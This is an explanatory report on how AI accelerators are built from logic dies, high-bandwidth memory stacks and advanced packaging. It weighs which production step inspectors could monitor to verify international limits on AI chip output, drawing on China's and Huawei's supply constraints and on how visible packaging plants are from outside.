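# Monitoring high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to verify limits on AI chip production

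## How an AI accelerator is assembled and who makes its parts

AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models. In the leading ones, one or more large chips do the arithmetic, and stacks of very fast memory sit beside them in the same package. Separate factories, often in different countries, make the chips, make the memory, and join the two.

If states agreed to limit or track accelerator production, someone would have to check the numbers. They could do this most obviously at the factories that make the processors, or they could monitor the memory stacks or the packaging step instead. Judging these alternatives requires some knowledge of how an accelerator is assembled. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip output from company accounts and analysts' reports, lists three inputs that chips such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 all need in *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints*: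 logic dies from the most advanced production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join them. A die is a piece of silicon circuitry cut from a wafer, and the logic die does the accelerator's calculations.

### Why the memory has to be fast

An accelerator's arithmetic units sit idle when memory doesn't deliver data fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory delivers each second. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares HBM to a factory's stockroom and conveyor belt combined.

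The H100 shows how large the shortfall can be. It holds 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and reads it at about 3 terabytes (TB) a second, according to preliminary figures Nvidia (2022) gave at the chip's launch. Suppose a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fill that memory. To produce one more token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes about 27 milliseconds. At two bytes each, there are 40 billion weights, and each needs roughly two operations. The H100 can do about a thousand trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the time it takes to read the weights.

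Operators reduce this memory bottleneck by serving many users in one pass, so that each weight is used in more calculations each time it is read. Training and processing a long prompt also depend more on arithmetic and are slowed less by memory. However, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that one measure of arithmetic speed on Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that memory now limits the speed of these machines more than arithmetic does.

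HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, stacked vertically and placed right next to the logic die. It is fast mainly because each stack has a thousand or more data connections working in parallel, far more than a memory module on a circuit board. Ma and Patterson put the bandwidth of a common DDR5 module at 51 GB a second and that of an HBM4 stack, running below its top speed, at about 1,600 GB a second. SK hynix, working with AMD, produced the first HBM in 2013. The table gives Ma and Patterson's figures for each generation since.

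| Generation | Introduced | Data connections per stack | Peak bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most DRAM dies per stack | Nvidia accelerator (number of stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 12 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | B100 (8) |
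| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | Rubin (8) |

Nvidia says its current Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4 in eight stacks and a memory bandwidth of up to 22 TB a second. AMD lists twelve stacks, 432 GB and 23.3 TB a second for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026. Both have 36 GB per stack. Bandwidth is a less reliable guide than capacity to the number of stacks. Rubin's bandwidth per stack is about 2.75 TB a second, well above the table's figure for HBM4, while the H100's was about 0.6 TB a second, well below the figure for HBM3.

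### Making the logic die

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, machines in a logic fab, the factory that makes logic dies, lay down a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Repeating this many times builds the transistors, and further rounds build the metal wiring above them. The whole sequence takes hundreds of steps.

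A single logic die can be at most about 850 square millimetres, and the H100's, at 814, is close to that limit. To fit more logic than one die can hold, designers put several dies in one package. Rubin has two full-sized compute dies, and the MI455X has eight smaller ones.

TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic dies for Nvidia and AMD. Samsung competes with TSMC as a contract chipmaker, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix bets on 3D HBM as next game-changer*. SMIC is the leading firm in China, and Huawei increasingly relies on it for its Ascend accelerators, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's output.

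### Making a memory stack

Meanwhile, a memory maker (SK hynix or Samsung in South Korea, or Micron in the United States) processes its own wafers for the HBM. The early steps resemble those in a logic fab and produce a wafer of DRAM dies. Unlike in ordinary DRAM, signals in HBM must pass straight through each die to reach the ones above and below.

They do so with through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal connections through the silicon. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) describes the main steps. The maker drills narrow holes into the wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with metal. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary support, the "handler", thins it, and finishes the back so the next die can connect there. Makers can form the TSVs before the transistors, between the transistors and the wiring, or after both, but thinning comes late in every case.

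An HBM4 stack measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, stands 775 micrometres high and has more than 20,000 TSVs, according to figures SK hynix gave at the Hot Chips conference, reported in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If sixteen DRAM dies and the die beneath them fit inside that height, each layer has less than 46 micrometres on average, including the gap to the next. Dies that thin warp easily, and SK hynix named warping and copper contamination among its main manufacturing concerns.

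After thinning, the maker cuts the wafer into dies and stacks them on a base die, which connects the memory to the processor. According to *DL-PIM* (2025), the base die contains circuits that exchange data with the processor, a central area where the TSVs carry signals and power upward, and a section for testing. Makers used a DRAM process to produce the base die in earlier generations, but HBM4 moves it to a logic process, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains.

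Manufacturers join the layers in different ways. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Samsung and Micron use thermocompression, in which a machine called a bonder presses each die down with heat so that tiny solder bumps connect the layers. A film between the dies fills the gaps. SK hynix melts the solder bumps and then fills the gaps with an injected liquid that hardens around the connections. SK hynix calls this mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF) and says it puts less pressure on the dies and controls warping better.

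Hybrid bonding joins layers without solder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) describes the steps. Each surface has copper contacts set into an insulator, usually silicon oxide. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces extremely flat, cleans them, activates them (often with plasma) and aligns them to within a fraction of a micrometre. The insulators bond weakly on contact, and heating then strengthens that bond and fuses the copper contacts together. Without solder bumps, the connections can be closer together and there is no gap between layers, which is why SK hynix presents the method as the way to build stacks of twenty or more dies. Most HBM today still uses solder.

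The maker tests completed stacks before shipping them, because one bad stack can ruin a far more expensive package. The industry calls a stack that passes a "known good stacked die".

### Joining memory to logic

The logic dies and memory stacks then go to a packaging plant, which mounts them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and attaches the interposer to a larger base that connects to the circuit board. This process is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). An ordinary circuit board could not connect the dies and stacks, because eight HBM4 stacks together need more than 16,000 data lines, not counting power and control, and each line must be only millimetres long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that conventional packaging cannot provide the wiring density that modern AI chips need.

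TSMC's *CoWoS®* page describes three forms of CoWoS. CoWoS-S uses one large sheet of silicon as the interposer, up to about 2,700 square millimetres. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. CoWoS-L, for the largest packages, embeds small silicon bridges only where dense wiring is needed. Another technique, EMIB, also uses small bridges, without a large interposer. An inspector who looked only for large silicon interposers would therefore miss some accelerators.

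The MI455X combines several of these methods. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, hybrid bonding attaches four compute dies to the top of each of two larger dies. CoWoS-L then connects the two larger dies to each other and to two input-output dies, and connects each larger die to six HBM4 stacks.

For decades, a chipmaker like TSMC produced the silicon and an outside packaging contractor put it in a case. These contractors are called OSATs, and large ones include ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. According to AnandTech, that changed as advanced packaging came to need precise tools and cleanrooms much like those of a logic fab, TSMC built them early, and customers such as Nvidia liked handing over a design and getting back a product ready to ship. TSMC is now a major packager alongside the contractors.

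The finished package goes through final tests, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. Manufacturers then mount it on a circuit board and install the board in a server. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, which with Rubin comes to 576 memory stacks. By then, counting the stacks requires opening the hardware, and even a look inside the package can be misleading. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that the H100 has six stacks around its die, but its most common versions ship with only five enabled.

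### Wafers, yield and H100-equivalents

Factories state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin processing each month. Turning that into a number of chips requires the yield, the share of dies, stacks or packages that work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the conversion for an accelerator with one logic die:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

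A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of the H100's size, allowing for waste around the edge. At a die yield of 65% and a packaging yield of 97%, making 100,000 H100s takes about 2,640 wafers. But Epoch AI puts typical die yields on advanced processes at 50% to 85%, and across that range the same wafers could produce between 77,000 and 131,000 accelerators. A monitor who knew exactly how many wafers were started, but not the yield, could therefore estimate output only roughly.

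Yield also depends on design. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one, and yield drops exponentially with area. With one defect per ten square centimetres, a simple model gives a yield of 51% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 67% for one of 400. Those are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's 2025 and 2026 accelerators, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei switched to the smaller die to improve yield. Losses in memory stacks compound with each layer. If adding each die succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of twelve-die stacks work and 85% of sixteen-die stacks do.

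Packaging plants also give figures in wafers per month, but their wafers carry interposers. At CoWoS-S's maximum interposer size, at most 26 fit on a wafer by area alone, and fewer fit in practice, so a thousand packaging wafers and a thousand logic wafers correspond to very different numbers of accelerators.

Accelerators vary widely in computing power, so analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's expected 2026 production of 1.5 million Ascend chips amounts to only 880,000 H100-equivalents.

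The H100-equivalent leaves out memory, networking and software. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100 but 144 GB of memory. One H100-equivalent of computing power therefore comes with about 288 GB of memory on Ascend 950DTs and 80 GB on an H100. A monitor who knew only how much HBM a country had used could misjudge its computing power by a factor of more than three.

### Where a treaty could count

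An agreement that limits AI chip production, or only requires companies to report it, depends on knowing how many chips are made. Inspectors could count compute dies at the fab, high-bandwidth memory stacks at the memory maker, or finished packages at the packaging plant. One Nvidia Rubin GPU would count as two compute dies, eight memory stacks or one package.

The three counts would not match exactly even if everyone were honest, because when packaging fails, the plant discards the logic dies and memory stacks along with the package. At a 97% packaging yield, making 100,000 H100s uses about 515,000 stacks, about 15,000 of which are scrapped. That is enough memory for 3,000 more accelerators, so inspectors would want to see the scrap.

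The counts would also fall at different times. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Its *Methodology* instead counts from the finished wafer and assumes 10 weeks. The memory must be at the plant before packaging begins, and a buyer may have stockpiled it well before then. A count at the logic fab would give the earliest warning, but it would cover dies that still need memory and packaging to become accelerators.

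## Choosing where to monitor: memory, packaging or logic fabs

Inspectors with a limited budget have to choose whether to focus on memory makers, packaging plants or logic fabs. Five properties make a production step a good place to count output. Few firms should perform the step, so that a small inspectorate can cover them all. Every accelerator should have to go through it. Its output should be easy to distinguish from ordinary chips, so that inspectors don't spend their time sorting AI parts from phone parts. The output should also be hard to stockpile, because parts stored before the agreement could be used in accelerators that inspectors would never count. New plants should be slow to build, so that the list of sites stays complete.

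No step does well on all five.

| Test | High-bandwidth memory | Advanced packaging | Leading-edge logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Good: three firms make about 97% | Fair and getting worse: TSMC has roughly 70% of 2026 capacity | Good: TSMC makes about 90% |
| No substitute | Fair: slower memory suits some uses | Fair: rival methods do the same job | Good: every accelerator needs logic dies, though not always the most advanced |
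| Output easily told from ordinary products | Good for finished stacks, poor for DRAM wafers | Fair: mostly accelerators, but also server CPUs and switch chips | Poor: about 12% went to the largest AI chip designers in 2025 |
| Hard to stockpile | Poor: China bought 13 million stacks | Good: a plant cannot save up packaging work | Poor: Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies |
| Slow to replicate | Fair: a large DRAM maker can convert lines | Poor: TSMC's capacity roughly doubled in 2026 | Fair to good: SMIC's advanced capacity was due to grow by a third a year |

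### How concentrated each step is

In February 2026, AI Frontiers put the combined share of SK hynix, Samsung and Micron at 97% of HBM wafer production. To compare concentration across production steps, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

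For HBM, the largest supplier had about 57% of the market in 2025 and the index was 4,174. Shares of 22% and 21% for the other two firms fit that total:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.4.

| Step | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
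| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge logic | 92% (Taiwan) | No firm-level figure | – |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1 |

As of July 2026, Akimitsu presents these as 2025 market figures, although the logic figure comes from research published in 2021 and measures a country's share. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced logic fabrication, which would give logic an index of at least 8,100, the same as packaging. On this evidence, packaging and memory are no more concentrated in a few firms than logic fabrication is, so if they are better places to monitor, it is for some other reason.

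ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. But firms without them can also make accelerator dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that an older ASML model that China can buy is good enough for the class of logic in Huawei's accelerators. A monitor who tracked only EUV machines would miss Huawei's supply.

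The index also has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it hardly responds to small producers. If a single firm made the 3% of HBM that comes from outside the big three, it would add only nine points to the score, yet an inspectorate would worry about such a producer because the main firms' records wouldn't cover it. Second, the index depends on how the analyst defines the market. Akimitsu argues that each of these steps has few or no ready substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. That is convincing for EUV machines but less so for packaging, because other firms now offer processes that do much the same job as CoWoS.

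### Who packages accelerators now

TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates used by Epoch AI. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) cites a projection of 130,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, which would be roughly a ninefold increase in three years. Analysts have struggled to predict this growth. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, expected only 88,000 by the end of 2026.

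Packaging contractors are adding their own lines. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) estimates that contractors will supply 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, on top of 120,000 to 140,000 from TSMC. The contractors would hold between 26% and 33% of the total. With those shares, the concentration index for packaging would fall from 8,100 to between 4,400 and 6,100, depending on how the contractors' share is split among them. Packaging would be only slightly more concentrated than memory.

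But the contractors' share of accelerators has been much smaller than their share of capacity. In the same forecast, DIGITIMES expected plants outside TSMC to have 28% of CoWoS-type capacity in 2026, but to package only about 8% of high-end accelerators in 2025.

That could change as contractors take on more of the packaging. ASE, its sister company SPIL, and Amkor, among others, have long attached finished interposers to substrates under licence from TSMC. In August 2026 TrendForce reported that TSMC had decided to outsource much more of the earlier stage too, in which the dies go onto the interposer. ASE and SPIL are also building their own lines for that stage, so a chip designer could have TSMC make the wafers and ship them straight to a contractor for all the packaging. Those accelerators would then be missing from TSMC's packaging records, although its logic fab records would still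 show the wafers leaving. Powertech, another Taiwanese contractor, has won orders from US AI chip firms for a process that competes with CoWoS-L, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech*.

Intel's share is probably still very small, and a count of interposer wafers would miss it because Intel uses EMIB instead of interposers. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that Intel is preparing EMIB-T, the newest version, for high-volume production to serve customers in 2027. *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026) reports that Google is likely to be one of those customers and that Amazon is testing EMIB. It also cites TrendForce's view that CoWoS-L will remain the main method for AI chips until 2028. Some packaging orders have already spilled over to Intel's plants in Malaysia (TrendForce, *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains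 Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover*, 2026).

New packaging lines can start up quickly by chip industry standards. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, and in October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put it at eight months. A company that already has a suitable cleanroom could therefore open a line within about a year of deciding to. Many existing sites are possible locations. A directory that SEMI, the industry association, helps compile covers more than 820 chip assembly and test facilities worldwide. Most do much simpler work, but inspectors could not treat today's short list of advanced plants as permanent.

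### Telling AI parts from other parts

The best case for monitoring high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging is that they are used mostly for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies went into products such as phones and computers.

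Epoch AI used each company's estimated chip sales to calculate the wafers and memory those chips required, then divided by world supply in the months when factories would have made the parts. Sales volumes, yields and HBM prices are all uncertain, but only a very large error could close the gap between 12% and 90%.

An inspectorate that could account for 99% of wafers would leave about four times as many accelerator dies unaccounted for at the logic fabs as at the packaging step. Epoch AI puts the supply of advanced logic in that period at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. One per cent of that is about 33,000 wafers, which would provide the logic for about 1.3 million H100s at the yields in the H100 example above. CoWoS supply was about 600,000 wafers. One per cent of that is 6,000 wafers, enough for at most 160,000 packages with the largest CoWoS-S interposer, or 320,000 logic dies if each package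 holds two.

Packaging's advantage has probably shrunk since 2025. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Nvidia also uses CoWoS for its Vera server CPUs and its network switch chips, and that the CPUs need more than 100,000 wafers. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC's lines are full and it gives accelerators priority, so other companies' server CPUs are moving to the contractors. A new CoWoS-type line at ASE or Amkor therefore doesn't prove accelerator production. Inspectors would need to know what goes into the packages, and HBM stacks would be the most useful clue.

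HBM passes this test better, at least after stacking, because few products other than accelerators justify its price. But before stacking, an HBM wafer is a DRAM wafer with extra holes for vertical connections, and the factories that make it also make memory for laptops and phones.

### Huawei's dies and China's memory

The clearest evidence that memory can limit accelerator production comes from China. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to Chinese buyers, while SMIC kept expanding its logic fabs. HBM became scarce as logic capacity grew, which is close to a natural experiment on which of the two limits production.

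In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced logic capacity to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In their baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend accelerators needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei also had what remained of more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in breach of US export controls.

On the memory side, China had bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung. An Ascend 910C uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out around the end of 2025. From then on Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, which they thought could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026:

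2,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per accelerator = 250,000 accelerators

They gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000, down from 805,000 Ascends of all types in 2025. They projected that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough memory for all of China's leading-edge logic capacity.

A rough calculation suggests that the larger number is, if anything, low. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, and about 41 of them work at the 51% yield in the simple model described earlier. Each 910C needs two dies, so five million accelerators a year would take about 20,000 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses. That is only a third of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026, and it equals the most that their baseline allocates to Ascend. The projection seems to leave most of SMIC's advanced wafers for phone chips and other customers.

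The conclusion that memory was the limit doesn't depend much on SMIC's yield either. At 20,000 wafers a month, logic would have limited production to 300,000 accelerators only if fewer than three dies per wafer worked. China's behaviour in trade talks also suggests that memory was the limit. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is weaker evidence than the wafer calculation, because negotiators may ask for what they expect to get.

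The 300,000 figure has proved less accurate. In February 2026 AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese firms would make about 7 million units of HBM that year, enough for some 600,000 accelerators of the H100's class. The article calls the units "dies", but its arithmetic works only if they are finished stacks. At eight per accelerator, 7 million stacks would supply 875,000 accelerators, and a 70% packaging yield reduces that to about 610,000. The estimate of China's memory supply had therefore risen 3.5-fold in five months. Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 is five times the original projection, though part of that gap comes from Huawei's switch from the 910C to new designs. Even so, 1.5 million is well short of 5 million. Patel and colleagues appear to have identified the scarce input correctly but underestimated how much of it China would have. The discussion of China's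 own industry below covers the forecasts for later years and whether memory remains the limit there.

Huawei's experience also shows the risk of stockpiling. It obtained both dies and stacks in bulk before controls cut off the supply, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the memory controls. Buyers' records could reveal some of this stockpiling. Packaging capacity can't be stockpiled, because a plant that is idle in March can't use that month's capacity in June. The plant can stockpile only finished accelerators.

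China could build accelerators without HBM by using the slower memory made for graphics cards and phones. Patel and colleagues judged this memory unsuitable for training leading language models with current methods or for serving them on a large scale. Other accelerator designs, which a later section covers, make their judgment less certain.

### Why the scarcest step may not be the best place to count

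Scarcity alone is not a good enough reason to choose an input for monitoring, because a scarce input can still be hard to measure. CXMT's HBM was the input that mattered most for Chinese accelerators in 2026, yet two sets of well-informed analysts, working from outside the factories, differed 3.5-fold on how much of it there would be. Inspectors with access to CXMT's production lines could estimate output far more accurately, but that would be true whether or not HBM was scarce.

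Inspectors need a step that every accelerator passes through, but that step can have spare capacity. One benefit of scarce capacity is that when every packaging line is full, anyone who wants to package undeclared accelerators has to displace a customer, who will notice. If some lines are idle, a cheat needs only staff and materials.

A limit on production would create idle lines. Suppose an agreement held accelerator output to half its 2026 level. If packaging plants had been running close to 200,000 wafers a month, mostly for accelerators, nearly 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity would go idle, as would HBM lines and some of the logic fabs. Packaging would stop being a bottleneck as soon as the agreement took effect, but the machines would still be in place. Inspectors would have to check that the idle lines were really idle, which is a different task from counting the output of busy lines.

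The limiting step also shifts without a treaty. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS and HBM limited accelerator production in 2025. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 TSMC's most advanced logic lines were short of capacity too. In October TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Packaging forecasts conflict. In June TrendForce relayed an expectation that the CoWoS shortfall would shrink from 20% of demand to 10% by the end of the year. But by late October TSMC was reportedly considering a price rise of up to 20%, which suggests that capacity was still short. Packaging is still tight, but it is no longer the only tight step, and an inspection system that took years to negotiate could easily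 arrive after the shortage had moved to another step.

Some proposals for AI agreements depend heavily on how concentrated chip production is today. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that TSMC's dominance of packaging and logic, the three HBM makers and ASML's monopoly make it feasible to monitor chip production, and to halt it if monitoring fails. They consider such a system technically sufficient "as of today", but leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis. Their system would track each chip from the fab through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled data centre, so it doesn't depend on a single checkpoint. They also state that CoWoS has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. That is still true of any single rival, but less certain for the contractors taken together, which may have over a quarter of capacity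 this year.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that tracking new chips would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. He also thinks that keeping it concentrated would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. That seems plausible for logic fabs and EUV machines. Packaging would be harder to keep concentrated, because TSMC's customers want second suppliers and are paying for them. An agreement probably could not stop this, but it could require firms to declare a new packaging line when they order its machines. At current lead times, inspectors would then have seven months or more to add the site to their list before the line could run.

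## Inspecting and observing advanced packaging plants

### What an outsider can see

Inspectors can only visit plants they know about. To find an undeclared one, they would have to rely on satellite images, building permits and utility data. A packaging plant is harder to recognise than a leading-edge logic fab in nearly all of these sources.

Logic fabs stand out most for their electricity use. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), which the US standards agency wrote when TSMC applied for a subsidy, gives an expected use of 2.85 gigawatt-hours a day for each of the site's three fabs, an average of 119 megawatts (MW). Taiwan News reports an estimated peak of 210 MW for TSMC's third fab in Kaohsiung and annual use of 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 205 MW, so the fab would run close to its peak day and night. Large data centres also run close to their peak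 around the clock, but they don't need plants next door to supply bulk gases. Two companies are building such plants for TSMC in Arizona.

SK hynix describes a packaging plant's needs in *SK & Project Overview* (2025), a leaflet for the future neighbours of its factory in West Lafayette, Indiana. The factory will stack and package HBM but not join it to logic dies, though much of the work is similar. SK hynix says its packaging work involves only 20% as many process steps as making the wafers. If electricity use fell in proportion, a packaging plant that handled as many wafers as one Arizona fab would draw about 24 MW, as many ordinary factories do. That figure is a guess, since some steps need far more power than others.

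Water use is a weaker clue. SK hynix expects to use 2.8 million gallons a day, about half as much as one Arizona fab, and some other industries use more water for their size. The Taipei City Government's *單位用水量計算參考* (2019), a reference for planners, allows semiconductor plants 159 cubic metres a day per hectare, textile dyeing works 495 and circuit-board plants 515. A search for chip factories based on water use would therefore turn up many dye works. TSMC plans to recycle at least 95% of its water in Arizona, which would cut the fabs' intake without changing their output.

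The table adds TSMC's figures on its packaging plant at Zhunan, and figures on two plants Amkor is building in Arizona from Construction Dive and I-Connect007's *Amkor Technology Breaks Ground on New Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Campus*. It also uses figures from The Online Citizen's *TSMC plans new Tainan fab by 2028* (2026) and takes the cost of TSMC's Arizona fabs from the Arizona Technology Council's *Biden Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC*.

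| Feature | Packaging plants | Leading-edge logic fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Zhunan: 14.3 hectares. Amkor: 42 hectares for two plants | Tainan: 15.5 hectares. Kaohsiung: about 17 hectares |
| Average power | Perhaps 24 MW (rough estimate) | Arizona: 119 MW. Kaohsiung: 205 MW |
| Water per day | SK hynix: 10,600 cubic metres | Arizona: 18,000–25,900 cubic metres per fab |
| Cost per plant | SK hynix: $3.9 billion. Amkor: $3.5 billion | Arizona: about $22 billion |
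| Jobs per plant | SK hynix: 1,000. Amkor: up to 1,500 | Tainan: 1,400. Arizona: 1,100–2,000 |

The two can be told apart by their power use and cost, but hardly by their land or staff. However, a government that wanted to hide a plant could also hide its budget.

Construction time seems to depend more on the country than on the type of plant. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four years from groundbreaking to the expected start of volume production. In Taiwan, the Tainan fab went to environmental review in March 2026 and is due for completion in 2028. Work on two packaging plants in Chiayi was due to begin in May 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024), and they started production in June 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*, 2026).

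Cleanrooms are even less useful for distinguishing packaging plants from logic fabs from outside. Amkor's two plants will have about 70,000 square metres of cleanroom, while each Arizona fab will have about double the cleanroom area of a standard logic fab, according to I-Connect007's *TSMC Arizona, U.S. Department of Commerce Announce up to US$6.6 Billion*. Satellites can't measure air cleanliness, which now differs little between the two kinds of plant anyway. The most distinctive equipment is also indoors. A logic fab needs lithography scanners that print very fine patterns, while a packaging plant uses coarser ones and needs bonders, which a later section covers.

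TSMC's AP8 plant, a converted Innolux display factory, might look much the same in satellite images taken before and after the conversion. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecasts that AP8 will process more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, about 30% of TSMC's projected total. A display factory already has a large cleanroom and water treatment, so this conversion doesn't show that any warehouse could be used. By contrast, the construction at Chiayi would be easy to see in satellite images. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* describes sugarcane fields there turning into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

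A secret line could be far smaller than either. At most 26 of the largest CoWoS-S interposers fit on a wafer, so packaging 100,000 accelerators of that size a year would take at least 320 wafers a month. Zhunan can process more than a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, so the secret line would need 0.4% of its capacity. Even if the line needed ten times as much space per wafer as Zhunan, it would take up only about half a hectare, the size of an ordinary warehouse. Making the logic dies for 100,000 H100s a year would take even fewer wafers, about 220 a month, but each wafer would go through hundreds of steps and several lithography scanners, which are much harder to buy secretly than packaging tools.

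People are a better source of information than satellites about a site that small. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well and list chip production among the things these methods could verify. A packaging line needs experienced engineers, and the industry that employs them is small enough for former colleagues to notice when a group of them disappears.

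### Known sites and new ones

The table lists the main sites outside China for CoWoS and rival processes. A later section covers the Chinese contractors. TweakTown's *TSMC is already buying equipment for two CoWoS advanced packaging plants* names TSMC's five older plants.

| Operator | Site | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Hsinchu, Tainan, Longtan, Taichung, Zhunan | Operating |
| TSMC | AP8, a second plant in Tainan | Operating and still adding capacity |
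| TSMC | AP7, Chiayi | Two plants starting up, a third under construction, more planned |
| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | Planned; machines could arrive from late 2027 |
| ASE and SPIL | Taiwan | Finishing TSMC's packages and building complete lines of their own |
| Powertech | Taiwan | Has orders for a rival to CoWoS-L |
| Amkor | Peoria, Arizona | Under construction; production due in early 2028 |
| Intel | Malaysia and the United States | Packaging with EMIB; newest version due in volume in 2027 |
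| Samsung | South Korea | Offers its own interposer-based process |

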